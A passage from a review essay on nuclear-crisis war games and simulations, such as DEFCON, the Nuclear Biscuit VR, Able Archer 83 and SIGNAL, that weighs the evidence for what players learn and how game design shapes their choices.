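The researchers then interviewed 20 participants who had played the game, for 15 to 45 minutes each, and sorted their comments by theme. In 26 comments, players connected the game with the real world and expressed concern about nuclear war. In 11 they denied any connection, and in four they saw one but were not worried, because they felt worrying was futile. These are counts of comments, not people, so a few talkative players may account for many of them.

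Detachment came up 22 times. One player compared DEFCON with shooting games such as *Call of Duty*, in which a player who kills can also be killed, and found DEFCON worse because the person giving the orders is never in danger. This is quite a sophisticated thought about nuclear command that a questionnaire would not have captured. Others were bored, or thought the graphics looked like something from the 1980s. One resented the sound of the woman crying, which they saw as an attempt to plant the idea that nuclear war is bad, and asked why the designers hadn't used "jungle jumping music".

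The interviews show that some players could reflect on the game when asked. The questions included whether DEFCON made them more worried about nuclear war or changed how they thought about it. Waddington and colleagues concede that such questions may have prompted some of the reflection, so the interview was in effect a debrief. They didn't interview any of the readers, who might have had equally thoughtful things to say about Iran.

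### The Nuclear Biscuit

DEFCON players command whole arsenals in a war they know is happening. The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality simulation, puts one person in the position of an American president who has to decide whether a war has started. It is named after the "biscuit," the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed it with Princeton University and Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. Global Zero provided most of the money.

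Borger, a journalist, tried the simulation for *The Guardian* and describes it in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021). The headset placed him behind the desk in the Oval Office, where a muted television was reporting Russian troop movements. A siren sounded and a military officer led him to a lift. In the underground situation room, a voice in his earpiece told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably heading for American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. At the same time, a Secret Service agent was telling him about helicopters to evacuate him. It took him some minutes to realise that, as president, he could order someone to turn the siren off.

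A general then pointed to a clock on the table showing 12 minutes and 44 seconds. He said the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if Borger had not decided by the time it reached zero. This is the reason for launching on warning, or firing the missiles before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. The deadline puts a lot of pressure on the player, but it matters less than it seems to, because a real president would still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea.

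The officer laid three sheets of paper on the desk with options for attacking Russia. The most limited would hit Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million people. A larger attack on Russia's forces would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest would also target Russia's leaders and war industries, killing 30 to 45 million. Borger asked whether hackers could have faked the warning, and nobody could rule it out. His national security adviser recalled something in the daily briefing about an attempted cyberattack on the warning system. One aide asked Borger how he would face the country if he did nothing.

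Borger rejected all three sheets. He ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, to begin only after the first missiles had landed and confirmed that Russia's attack was real. The session ended without revealing whether it was, so a player who launched at a false alarm would not find out. The Nuclear Biscuit falls short of NATO's definition of a war game because its players make a decision under pressure but never have to respond to the consequences.

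#### What players chose and felt

The designers first showed the simulation in February 2020 at the Munich Security Conference, where more than 100 officials, diplomats and experts used it, according to The New European's *the brain and the bomb*. Between September and December 2021 they collected research data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three attacks and that very few had decided not to respond. Riles, introducing an interview with Weiner in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, says two-thirds launched. The two accounts may describe different groups of participants, but neither gives a breakdown.

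Weiner told Borger that participants wished they had known more but felt they had to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to make it stop. Borger froze in the last few minutes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, in its summary of a 2024 seminar with the designers, described one experiment and two controlled observations whose results cast doubt on the assumption that a president under attack would weigh the options rationally. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of play and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, an online data archive. They do not appear to have published a full paper on the virtual reality results, so the percentages are hard to check.

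The high launch rate may also depend on the three sheets of paper. Weiner later tested this in a survey without headsets, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when the list of options included not launching, and most of the change seemed to come from people who would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths. Because only the list differed, the survey is better evidence of the list's effect than the simulation is. (SIGNAL, an online nuclear game built as an experiment, also varies one feature at a time.) A related survey by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and his colleagues asked about bombing Iran. Some people who refused to kill either 100,000 or two million civilians when shown only one of those figures were willing to kill 100,000 when shown both.

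In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. The surveys involved members of the public, not presidents, but the change would cost almost nothing and seems unlikely to do harm.

Researchers learned all of this by watching people play or answer questions, but nothing the designers have described measures what the players learned. Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, said after his session that "you walk into that simulation and come out a changed person", but nobody tested whether he or anyone else had changed. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that the designers took the simulation to Congress in January 2022, where more than 30 senior staff members tried it. Weiner hoped that members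 of Congress would see the consequences of their own choices about nuclear policy. There is no evidence about whether anyone voted or advised differently afterwards.

The virtual reality simulation would not be difficult to evaluate. The German studio Kurzgesagt made an eight-minute animated film based on it, which Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports had over 6.5 million views within six months. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film or use the headset, then test both groups a month later on how launch decisions work. If both groups scored the same, the film would be a much cheaper way to teach.

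The Nuclear Biscuit might be more valuable as a rehearsal. Its designers told Borger they had found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill for this decision. The others sometimes joined tabletop exercises but more often sent someone in their place. After even one session, a president would at least know to have the siren turned off.

### The Officer's Dilemma and Nuclear Decisions

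Few teachers can give every student a headset, but two cheaper designs need only a classroom or a web browser. *The Officer's Dilemma* (2026) is a 30-to-45-minute lesson plan from the Carnegie Council, a New York organisation that works on ethics in international affairs. Students form five groups and hear about an officer in "Country A" whose screen shows a missile coming from "Country B". If the officer reports the alarm, Country A will automatically retaliate. The groups spend ten minutes deciding whether to report it, then present their reasons, debate them as a class and vote.

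The teacher then reveals that the story is based on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when sunlight on clouds set off a satellite warning of American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. Students learn this after committing to an answer, so they have a reason to care about it. The teacher spends the remaining time on the decline of arms control and gives students reflection questions, usually as homework.

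The scenario could be more accurate. The lesson plan states that Petrov faced "this exact scenario" and chose not to report. By his own later account, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, which is not one of the two options the class votes on, and his superiors would have made any decision to retaliate. The scenario also warns that millions of Country A's residents could die if the officer stays silent and the attack is real, but a retaliatory strike would not save them, because it cannot stop a missile already in the air.

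The exercise also risks teaching students to judge decisions by their outcomes. Students who voted to report the alarm learn that they might have ended the world, and those who voted against learn that they were right. But neither group could have known that the alarm was false, and on another night it could have been real. Petrov had some grounds for his judgement, including that the system showed only five missiles, when a real surprise attack would probably have involved hundreds. Giving the class that detail before the vote would lead to a better discussion about evidence. The lesson plan includes no test of what students learn.

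Nancy Gallagher of the University of Maryland wrote *Nuclear Decisions*, an online game from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, in 2018 and 2019. In an interview about the game, she argues that nuclear crises result from years of choices about weapons, diplomacy and arms control, and she thinks it is a mistake to focus on the last few minutes of a crisis. Players make a series of policy decisions, each of which raises or lowers several variables. For example, a player who lets routine contacts with Russia lapse may later have fewer ways to find out whether an apparent launch is real. Every option comes from an actual policy debate, and Gallagher left out the technical jargon.

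In her own classes, Gallagher has students play several times, including once as a hawk and once as a dove, and compare what happens. In most exercises, players see only one course of events and have to guess how another would have gone. However, the outcomes her students compare reflect Gallagher's own judgement of where each policy leads. If arms control always leads to better outcomes in the game, that is because she wrote it that way. She does not report testing what her students learned from the comparison.

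## University and staff college classes on nuclear crises

Instructors at universities and at staff colleges, which train mid-career military officers, can spend a whole day or several weeks of classes on a nuclear crisis. That gives students time to learn complicated rules, absorb a long briefing and argue about the result. Instructors also have time to test students, though few have published any scores.

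### Able Archer 83

Students at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College designed the card game Able Archer 83 in a seminar on educational war games. They named it after the NATO exercise of November 1983, which some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack. According to Combe, one of the designers, the game is meant to teach players that a national strategy has to balance priorities, risks and resources, that the security environment keeps changing, and that leaders have to act on ambiguous and incomplete information.

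One player runs the United States and the other the Soviet Union. Each begins by choosing a strategy card, which sets the minimum scores that player needs on three priorities. The American priorities are military superiority, détente and the NATO alliance. The Soviet priorities are intelligence collection, a stronger Eastern Bloc and the ability to strike first. Each player builds a deck of 25 cards, which describe real events of the period or plausible invented ones. Players use these cards to raise their own scores and hold down their opponent's. Some cards work better when played after certain others. Others block a player's own later moves or help the other side.

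The designers turned each objective into a rule. Players have to balance priorities because they need to reach their targets on all three scores, so an American player who builds up the military and neglects détente cannot win. The environment changes when a player forces the opponent to switch to a different government agency, which changes the available moves, or when a card shifts the scale of alert levels. Whoever drives that scale to DEFCON 1 loses. Information is incomplete because neither player knows which scores the other needs. In one session, the Soviet player had reached two targets and the American only one, but the Soviet player lost on the last turn by playing a card that lifted the American past all three.

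The game is a memorable way to learn that an opponent's aims matter. But in 1983 the frightening question was whether the other side was about to attack, and players have little reason to ask it because both know that starting a nuclear war means losing.

In test sessions, the Soviet player won the vast majority of games. The American deck had more powerful combinations, but they were more complex. The Soviet cards took fewer resources and less time to use, which probably suited people playing for the first or second time. The alert scale was also "largely a nonfactor", a serious weakness in a game about a nuclear scare. The designers had used screens to hide each player's board and scores, but Combe later thought it might be better to remove them, so that players could see their opponent's scores without knowing which ones counted.

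The team evaluated the game with a survey, a guided discussion, an observation checklist and tests before and after play. Combe reports a favourable preliminary result but does not give scores or the number of players. In an endnote, Combe claims that the game had educational value for all three objectives, but in the main text he claims this only for the first two and concedes that the game did not fully support the third, on ambiguity. Combe notes that before-and-after tests may need a control group but does not describe one.

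Part of the trouble was that the test used terms missing from the game, such as "mirror imaging", which means assuming that an adversary sees events as you do. The team noticed the problem early but kept the test unchanged so that all the results would be comparable. They had been working on the objectives, the game and the test at the same time, under pressure from the academic calendar and pandemic restrictions. Combe advises other designers to settle the objectives first, then finish the game, then write the assessment, refining each through repeated trials before starting the next.

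Putting the objectives first is uncontroversial, but the rest of the order is more debatable, because a designer who writes the test last may be tempted to ask only about what the game happens to cover. Kuehn (2021), in *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames*, recommends backward design, in which teachers decide what evidence would show that students had learned something and build the activity to produce it. With this approach, the team would have decided early how a player could demonstrate an understanding of mirror imaging, and might then have noticed that the game gave nobody the chance. Combe's order would still help with wording the questions, which has to wait until the game is finished.

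### The missing warheads

In 2011, about 45 students at Princeton University spent a Saturday in a simulated hunt for stolen nuclear warheads. In the scenario, the Pakistani government had collapsed, the army had taken over, and extremists had obtained at least one warhead, which they were expected to smuggle out of the country and sell. Hunzeker and Harkness (2014) describe in *The Strategy Project* how they built the simulation to teach uncertainty, friction and stovepiping, in which parts of a government fail to share what they know.

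Students in small groups communicate easily, so the designers had to make communication harder. They split each country's team into executive, military and diplomatic cells, each in its own room. No one could enter another cell's room, and the executive and military cells could let only one member out at a time. Players wrote their orders on carbon paper. A president who wanted to know what the generals were planning had to send someone to ask in the corridor, where a rival might overhear.

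One rule created friction by letting the executive cell move troops only under a plan that its military cell had already filed with the organisers' control cell. Each plan had to allow for the time a unit needed to mobilise, travel and unload. Each half-hour round represented a day, so an executive cell that wanted to act but had no suitable plan on file could lose a day or more of game time.

The players did not know where the warheads were. Before play began, the control cell had decided how the terrorists would try to move them and prepared several fallback plans. The warheads therefore had a definite route, though the organisers could use the fallback plans to make the search easier or harder. Each country wanted the warheads found, but its briefing packet also described its long-term interests in the region and how others might exploit the chaos.

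After about six rounds, a joint force of special operations troops caught two warheads just short of the border. By then, India and China had gone to war by accident. (Hunzeker and Harkness list the teams as the United States, India and Pakistan, yet they also describe Chinese executive and military cells, so it is unclear which teams took part.) Neither country trusted the other over their disputed border, and both moved troops there as a precaution. Their military cells had become very quick at writing plans and had begun to include conditional instructions, telling troops to patrol if they met nobody and to fire if they met an enemy unit. The executive cells could not keep up with the plans and started skimming them. Each thought it had only ordered troops into the area. The troops met and opened fire, and the first casualties set off further conditional plans.

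Students would probably remember this accident better than any lecture on stovepiping. But the rules made such an accident more likely than it would be in a real government, because they rewarded military cells for filing as many plans as possible and left a handful of students, with no staff, to read them all. Players could learn how a war might start without anyone choosing it, but not how often that happens.

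Hunzeker and Harkness call the simulation an effective way to teach strategy. They base this on how the game went and an hour-long debrief, and say they would like better evidence, perhaps from a quiz some weeks later. They are more wary of grading how well teams play. They had left out a points system because students tend to play for the points, and a grade would create the same incentive. When they ran a second simulation, about half the players had taken part in the first. These veterans dominated their teams and some newcomers felt pushed aside, so a team's performance could be a poor measure of what its weaker members had understood.

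Supplies and rooms for the event cost about $250. Another $5,000 paid for lunch and for the travel of the thirteen professionals who advised the cells, but Hunzeker and Harkness consider both expenses optional.

### A conference built to fail

Instructors at the University of Georgia wanted students to understand why governments that all fear nuclear war still fail to agree on what to do about it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. Members meet every five years to review progress and try to agree on a joint document. *Playing Games with Nuclear Bombs* (Berejikian and Berkemeier, 2021) found that students who heard about the disappointing record in an ordinary class would insist that governments should simply come together for the common good.

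In their simulation, students form fourteen national delegations to the next review conference, which takes seven class meetings. Each delegation receives a confidential memo with its country's interests and explicit instructions on what to achieve. The delegation then writes a working paper and presents it privately to the instructor, who plays the head of state, before addressing the conference. Next, the delegates divide into committees on disarmament, regional problems such as Iran and North Korea, and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Finally, they try to combine the committees' proposals into one document, and each delegation votes on approving it.

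Berejikian and Berkemeier use a method they call "designing failure", choosing countries that disagree on all three committee topics and whose alliances shift from one topic to the next. The United States and Australia both favour sanctions on North Korea but differ over abolishing nuclear weapons. Iran and Saudi Arabia both oppose Israel's nuclear programme, but Saudi Arabia deeply distrusts Iran's. Each delegation has written instructions that the others cannot read, and these may require a student who personally wants a world without nuclear weapons to block abolition. This makes the abstract idea of a conflict of interest concrete.

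Real conferences have failed in much the same way. In 2015 a dispute over the Middle East zone, one of the three committee topics, kept the members from agreeing on a final document. In 2022 Russia blocked the document over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. A memo written in 2020 could not have included that dispute, so the simulation is more useful for teaching why agreement is difficult than for predicting which issue will prevent it.

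Students should also hear in the debrief that the organisers picked the countries because they disagree. Otherwise they may conclude that such talks are hopeless, even though the conferences of 2000 and 2010 both produced agreed documents. A second round with a few instructions loosened would let them see which obstacles mattered most.

Students write a paper before the conference and a memo after it, and the instructors grade both. Comparing the two could show whether students explain disagreement better afterwards, but Berejikian and Berkemeier report only course evaluations. After the first run, held online in autumn 2020, over 90 per cent of students gave the class top marks for things like stimulating interest and encouraging critical thinking. Those ratings cover a semester-long course that ended with the simulation, so they are weak evidence even of how students reacted to the simulation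 itself.

### What officers say about learning from games

Rosen and Kerr (2024), in *Wargaming Preferences*, collected more detailed reactions by surveying officers on military operations courses at the US Naval War College between 2021 and 2023. About half of the 17 seminars played War at Sea, in which two teams plan and fight a naval battle on a map while umpires decide the results. The game has no nuclear element. Its scenarios were the Battle of Leyte Gulf in 1944 and the Falklands War of 1982.

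Before this part of the course, 98 students ranked eight ways of learning, which included reading, case studies, discussion, exams and activities such as war games. All 35 students who then played War at Sea filled in a second survey, as did 27 of the 63 who did not play. The number of players who ranked war games in their top three rose from 14 (40 per cent) to 27 (77 per cent). Among those who did not play, the share started at 33 per cent and changed little.

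Players also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they gave 4.6 to the game being enjoyable or engaging, 4.4 to understanding course concepts better after playing, and 1.5 to the statement that they would have preferred only lectures and seminars.

These are all reactions, including the rating for understanding, because the students were judging their own learning. Such judgements can be badly wrong. Rosen and Kerr cite a study of a Harvard physics class in which students felt they had learned less from active lessons, although tests showed they had learned more. Officers who have just enjoyed a game could as easily overestimate what they learned. Instructors also chose whether to use the game, and those who did may have passed on their enthusiasm. Rosen and Kerr conclude that playing made students more likely to recognise the value of war games,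 but they asked players to respond to the agreement statements only once, after the game, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

In an earlier article, the same researchers did measure learning, with objective test questions about Leyte Gulf. Students who played the game improved significantly and did better than those who had not played. This is much stronger evidence than the survey, but the players probably did better partly because they had spent longer on the battle. War at Sea usually takes six hours of class time on top of the ordinary case study. A fairer comparison would give the other students six more hours of seminars about the battle. The college can no longer run that comparison in these courses, because the department was so pleased with the game that it made war games compulsory.

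Rosen and Kerr also asked players which part of the exercise had taught them most. Players ranked the game itself first, the preparation second and the debrief last. Most writers on educational games would reverse that order. Rosen and Kerr say the students may have misjudged where their learning came from, or experienced officers may need the debrief less than scholars assume. Testing students before and after the debrief would help to show which explanation is right.

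### Gamer mode

Players may also learn things the instructor never intended. In *Gaming the Game*, Frank (2012) studied cadets using a war game to learn ground warfare tactics. Frank calls players' attitude "gamer mode" when they pursue whatever wins the game, even if it works against what they are supposed to be learning. Cadets slipped in and out of this mode in every session Frank analysed, and they understood the game differently than their instructors expected.

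Suppose a tactics game awards points for each hill a side holds when time runs out. A cadet who notices this may send exhausted troops up three undefended hills in the last minute. The cadet wins the game, but a real commander who did the same might lose those troops the next morning. Able Archer 83 carries a similar risk because its alert scale rarely affected who won, so a player who studied the rules closely would learn to pay little attention to the danger of nuclear war.

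The staff college instructors whom Kuehn interviewed worried that students who won would think they had found the one right answer. They also described students who "fight the game", blaming a defeat on faulty rules to avoid learning from it. Such complaints are sometimes justified. An American player who lost at Able Archer 83 and complained that the game favoured the Soviet side would have been right. An instructor who treats every complaint as an excuse may miss a real fault in the design, and the class loses a chance to discuss how a model can mislead.

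Designers have tried several remedies. The Princeton organisers kept no score, and the Able Archer team found it helpful to print the learning objectives in the rulebook. The instructors in Kuehn's study saw it as their job to bring players back to the purpose of the lesson during play. They could also assess a team's reasoning, whichever plan it chose, so that a well-argued plan that failed earned more credit than a trick that worked by luck. Referees can refuse a move that no real government could make, as RAND's did in the 1950s. Each remedy has a drawback. Without a score, students may care less about the result, and frequent interruptions make it harder to become absorbed in a crisis.

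In *To Learn or not to Learn*, by contrast, Alme and Hvidsten (2022) argue that teachers should not try to suppress this kind of behaviour during play. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they distinguish a mode of experience, which students need during the game, from a mode of reflection, which they need afterwards. Wanting badly to win helps students enter the mode of experience, and is harmful only if they never switch to reflection.

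This argument is persuasive for a game with a long and well-run debrief. The cadet who grabbed the hills could learn a lot from explaining what would happen to the troops the next day. But the argument relies heavily on the debrief, the part of the exercise that the Naval War College students valued least. Kuehn's instructors said there was never enough time for it, and that students found it hard to go from fast, independent play to hearing their performance criticized. Where the debrief is likely to be short, removing the scoring loopholes beforehand seems safer.

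Gamer mode also makes it risky to measure learning by watching people play. From 2022 to 2024 the Naval War College used a crisis exercise to assess how well its whole programme was working. *Using Crisis Action Planning Exercises to Assess Program Learning Outcomes* (Post and Rosen, 2024) concluded that the drawbacks of assessing the programme this way currently outweighed the advantages. Students may concentrate on winning, quiet team members leave little to assess, and observers can't follow every conversation. A separate test avoids most of these problems because each student answers it alone.

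### A trial without a game

The American public broadcaster GBH tested a set of teaching materials about nuclear weapons. Littenberg-Tobias, Jordan and Bukzin (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and Security Policy*, recruited nine high school teachers in nine states, who taught 25 classes between them. The researchers randomly assigned some of each teacher's classes to use the GBH materials for two to three weeks and others to have the teacher's usual lessons. They could match answers from before and after the lessons for 267 students.

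Students worked through interactive lessons, a timeline and a map, studied examples of political action, and made a short video about nuclear policy. The materials do not include role-play or any other game, so nobody played a government or had to make a decision in a crisis. The trial is useful here because it shows how much students can learn without a game, and how to measure that learning.

| Change between the two surveys | GBH materials | Usual lessons |
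|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | +13% | −1.4% |
| Written answers | +36% | +20% |
| Written question on risks other than use in war | +39% | +7% |
| Question linking the decline in nuclear testing to a treaty | +41% | +5% |
| Question on how many countries have nuclear weapons | +29% | −6% |
| Confidence in advocating on nuclear policy | +9% | +3% |

After adjusting for scores on the first test, students who had used the materials got about one more of the nine multiple-choice questions right than the other students. They also scored about one point higher on the written answers, and the people marking those did not know which group a student was in. These effects are large by the standards of research in schools.

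The comparison favours the materials because the test, which Littenberg-Tobias and colleagues wrote with help from experts, included subjects that the usual lessons often leave out. One teacher said that the normal course covered the United States and the Soviet Union from the 1940s through the 1980s. Students taught that course would be less likely to know how many countries have nuclear weapons today. The trial therefore shows that the whole package worked, but not how much its interactive format contributed. Students were not tested again later, so the trial also does not show whether they remembered the material.

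Even so, it is stronger evidence of learning than any published for the three nuclear simulations in this section, and unlike the DEFCON experiment, it measured knowledge. The same method would suit the Georgia conference. An instructor with several sections of one course could have some hold the conference while the others spend the same seven meetings on case studies of past conferences, with both groups using the same briefing papers. Factual questions alone would be too narrow a test because the conference is supposed to teach why states refuse to compromise. Students could also read about an unfamiliar negotiation and explain why it stalled.

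Students' confidence in advocating on nuclear policy, which psychologists call self-efficacy, rose by 9 per cent with the GBH materials and 3 per cent without them. Littenberg-Tobias and colleagues had thought learning about the scale of the problem might make students feel helpless, and they suggest that the stories of young activists and the video project may have prevented this. Students at a conference designed to fail get no such encouragement, and nobody has measured whether they leave feeling less able to change anything.

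Greater confidence did not bring stronger plans to act. Both groups said they intended to do more about nuclear issues, but the difference between them could have been due to chance, as could the difference in their interest in the subject. Yet 58 per cent of the students who used the materials said the materials had made them more interested. If the researchers had asked only that question, as most organisers of war games do, they would have reported an effect that their comparison did not find.

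## SIGNAL, an online nuclear game built as an experiment

Like the GBH trial, the online war game SIGNAL used random assignment. Its designers wanted to know whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, so they gave such weapons to the players in about half of the games and compared the results. The game produced unusually good data on how people play, but nobody appears to have checked whether players learned anything.

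Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, complain that most war games can't show what caused their outcomes, because organisers play them once or change them between sessions. If officials play a game in which both sides have hypersonic missiles and it ends in nuclear war, they can't tell whether the missiles caused the war, because nobody played the same game without them. Comparing many old games doesn't solve the problem, since the 26 Cold War games that Pauly studied covered different crises with different players. Goldblum and Reddie also distrust umpires, whose rulings could steer a game towards a result that suits its sponsor.

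Their remedy is experimental war gaming, in which organisers fix the rules, randomly assign players to versions that differ in one feature, and play each version many times. According to War on the Rocks, small runs and uncontrolled variables are still the norm.

Goldblum and Reddie developed SIGNAL at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues there and at two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. It went online in May 2019. They used it to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have limited effects, such as a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Some strategists think these weapons deter attacks, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe. Others think leaders would be more willing to fire one, and that an enemy could not tell an incoming small weapon from a large one. This disagreement can't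 be settled with historical evidence, because the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when no other country had any.

### How a game runs

*SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules. Three players lead the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange, each with about 40 hexagonal spaces on a shared map. Some spaces hold resources. Oil makes conventional attacks cheaper, iron makes building cheaper, precious metals bring in income and food supports the population. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that Green and Purple each start short of either oil or iron, which gives them a reason to trade or fight.

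A game has five rounds, and each begins with a signalling phase of up to five minutes. Players put up to twelve tokens on hexes where they might act. They also lay up to eight action cards face down, for one coin each. Opponents can see whether a card is for building, conventional force or nuclear weapons, but not which card it is. Meanwhile, players send one another public or private messages and make deals. The software carries out trades of coins and resources but does not enforce promises.

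In the action phase, players take turns in random order, with 45 seconds to play a card on one of their tokens or pass. Suppose Green has put a token on Purple's oil and played a conventional card. Purple answers with a nuclear card and a token on Green's territory. If Green sends in its infantry anyway, it has a 92 per cent chance of taking the oil, or 42 per cent if Purple has played a defence card there. Purple must then decide whether to carry out its threat, knowing that Green may have a nuclear card of its own.

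Nuclear weapons in SIGNAL never fail. A high-yield weapon destroys three hexes for the rest of the game, and a low-yield weapon destroys one. An electromagnetic pulse disables the target and the hexes around it until the round ends.

In the final phase of the round, called upkeep, players collect income and give up any towns or bases they can't feed. At the end of the game, the software ranks the players on how little territory they have lost, how many resources they control and how much they have built. The best player on each measure gets two points and the next gets one. Orange gets an extra point to compensate for having no nuclear weapons.

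Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons in the control games, while in the treatment games both also had low-yield and electromagnetic pulse weapons. The software applied the same rules every time, so no umpire could bias the result.

The designers also tried to keep players from thinking of real countries. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, recall that players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia, although it wasn't labeled as Russia. The team drew a less familiar map and avoided making any country red.

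### How often players used nuclear weapons

The team recruited players through social media, mailing lists, campus events and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that most recorded sessions came from paid participants, though about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public. *SIGNAL Post-Mortem* (Whetzel, 2020) reports 900 games in six months, about 430 of them usable. The researchers dropped games that lasted fewer than three rounds, games that lost a player, and games in which a member of the team or a computer had taken a player's place.

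Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games in *Evidence of the unthinkable*. They report 1,275 players, or three per game, but this probably counts some people more than once. The 900 games had 2,700 seats, but Whetzel reports only a little over 1,100 sign-ups.

Reddie and Goldblum also gave a separate sample a survey that used the same two sets of weapons. They report both studies' results as odds, and the percentages below are calculated from the coefficients in their tables.

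| | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon | 73% (152 of 209) | 73% (158 of 216) |
| The same, ignoring the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended using a nuclear weapon | 33% (34 of 104) | 64% (67 of 104) |
| Survey respondents who ranked a nuclear option first | 9% | 15% |

In the game, tailored weapons made a difference of less than half a percentage point. Given the number of games played, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 9, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

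Players knew that the fifth round was the last, so they could fire then with little fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, games with tailored weapons went nuclear slightly more often than the others, but chance could easily explain that gap too. They would need roughly 3,000 usable games for a good chance of confirming a difference of this size. Before the launch, Reddie told SIGNAL Magazine, in *Researchers Add Data Science to Art of Wargames*, that the goal was to collect thousands of game outcomes. About 270 of the 310 games that went nuclear did so before the final round, so last-minute strikes do not explain the high overall rate.

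Reddie and Goldblum also analysed nuclear use player by player, but this adds no evidence because the figures are exactly those of the game-by-game analysis counted twice. Either both nuclear players fired in every game where one did, which is hard to believe of 310 games, or the researchers entered each game's result for both players. The analysis of who fired first, which does not have this problem, shows that about 36 per cent of nuclear-armed players fired first, with or without tailored weapons.

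The paper concludes that nuclear use "appears more likely" when players have tailored weapons, which overstates a difference of less than half a point. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) more accurately reports no statistically significant difference.

### Why the survey gave a different answer

The survey respondents advised a national leader through three stages of a crisis: a rival's plan for a military base in a nearby country, a cyberattack from an unknown source, and a nuclear threat. Respondents whose side had tailored weapons were about twice as likely to recommend using a nuclear weapon. Reddie and Goldblum write "approximately three times as likely", but that figure is an odds ratio, and the coefficient in their table implies an odds ratio of nearly four.

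Chance is unlikely to explain why the two methods disagree. An effect as strong as the survey's would have raised the share of nuclear games from 73 per cent to about 91 per cent, a rise that would have been easy to detect in 425 games.

The list of options may explain part of the difference. Respondents could recommend as many responses as they liked, and those with tailored weapons apparently had three nuclear options while the others had one, so they had more chances to include one. When respondents had to rank their choices, few put a nuclear option first, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Weiner's survey on launch decisions found a similar effect.

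Players also had more reason than survey respondents to think before they acted. They paid for each card they played, could play only eight, and faced an opponent who might fire back. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks of nuclear conflict* (2019), Reddie argued that survey respondents have "no skin in the game" because they neither win nor lose anything by their answers.

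But the game may also have hidden a real effect. A small nuclear weapon might tempt a leader mainly because it would kill fewer civilians. In SIGNAL, players see no civilians, and a strike on an empty hex kills no one even within the game. A player willing to destroy three hexes has little reason to be tempted by a weapon that destroys one. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest instead that tailored weapons made little difference because both nuclear players had them. This can't explain the disagreement, since both sides had them in the survey too.

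The survey and the game gave more similar results on whether people use small weapons in place of large ones. In the survey, the share recommending a high-yield weapon fell from 33 to 20 per cent when tailored weapons were available. High-yield use also fell in the game, but only by about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Only the survey therefore provides good evidence of this substitution.

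Reddie and Goldblum had no record of real nuclear crises to check either method against, so they can't say which is closer to the truth. Their most useful finding may be that the choice of method can determine the result.

### Anonymous players and imaginary points

Letchford and colleagues saw some players ignore the game's goals. A few tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible. Others provoked people for fun or used nuclear weapons at random. Anonymity probably encourages this, but Letchford and colleagues point out that it also frees players from the expectations of an organisation or role. An officer playing in front of colleagues, for example, may act the way those colleagues expect an officer to act.

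Random assignment offers some protection against bias from troublemakers, because it should put about as many in each condition, where they would raise nuclear use by a similar amount. It offers less protection against bias from players who quit, because the researchers discarded their games. If players tended to quit after suffering a nuclear attack, and this happened more often with one set of weapons, the comparison would be biased.

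The objection that players lose only points is harder to answer. The designers gave nuclear weapons no special penalty because one would have discouraged the behaviour they wanted to study. A nuclear strike cost about as much as other military actions. This choice is not entirely neutral, because real leaders would face public horror and the deaths of their own people, and leaving those out also affects how players behave. The scoring also rewards destruction, since a player who wrecks a rival's territory moves up the ranking for territory kept. The 73 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a real crisis would go nuclear. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative, but only if tailored weapons would have a similar effect on people who had more to lose.

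Reddie and colleagues see this as part of a "trilemma" in which designers must trade off analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement. The International Crisis War Game, another experiment, balances these goals differently. Teams of experts spend three hours acting as a national security cabinet in a crisis involving possible cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The players are more realistic than SIGNAL's, but the opponent follows a script, so a team's actions in one round don't affect the next.

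### Whether the players need to be experts

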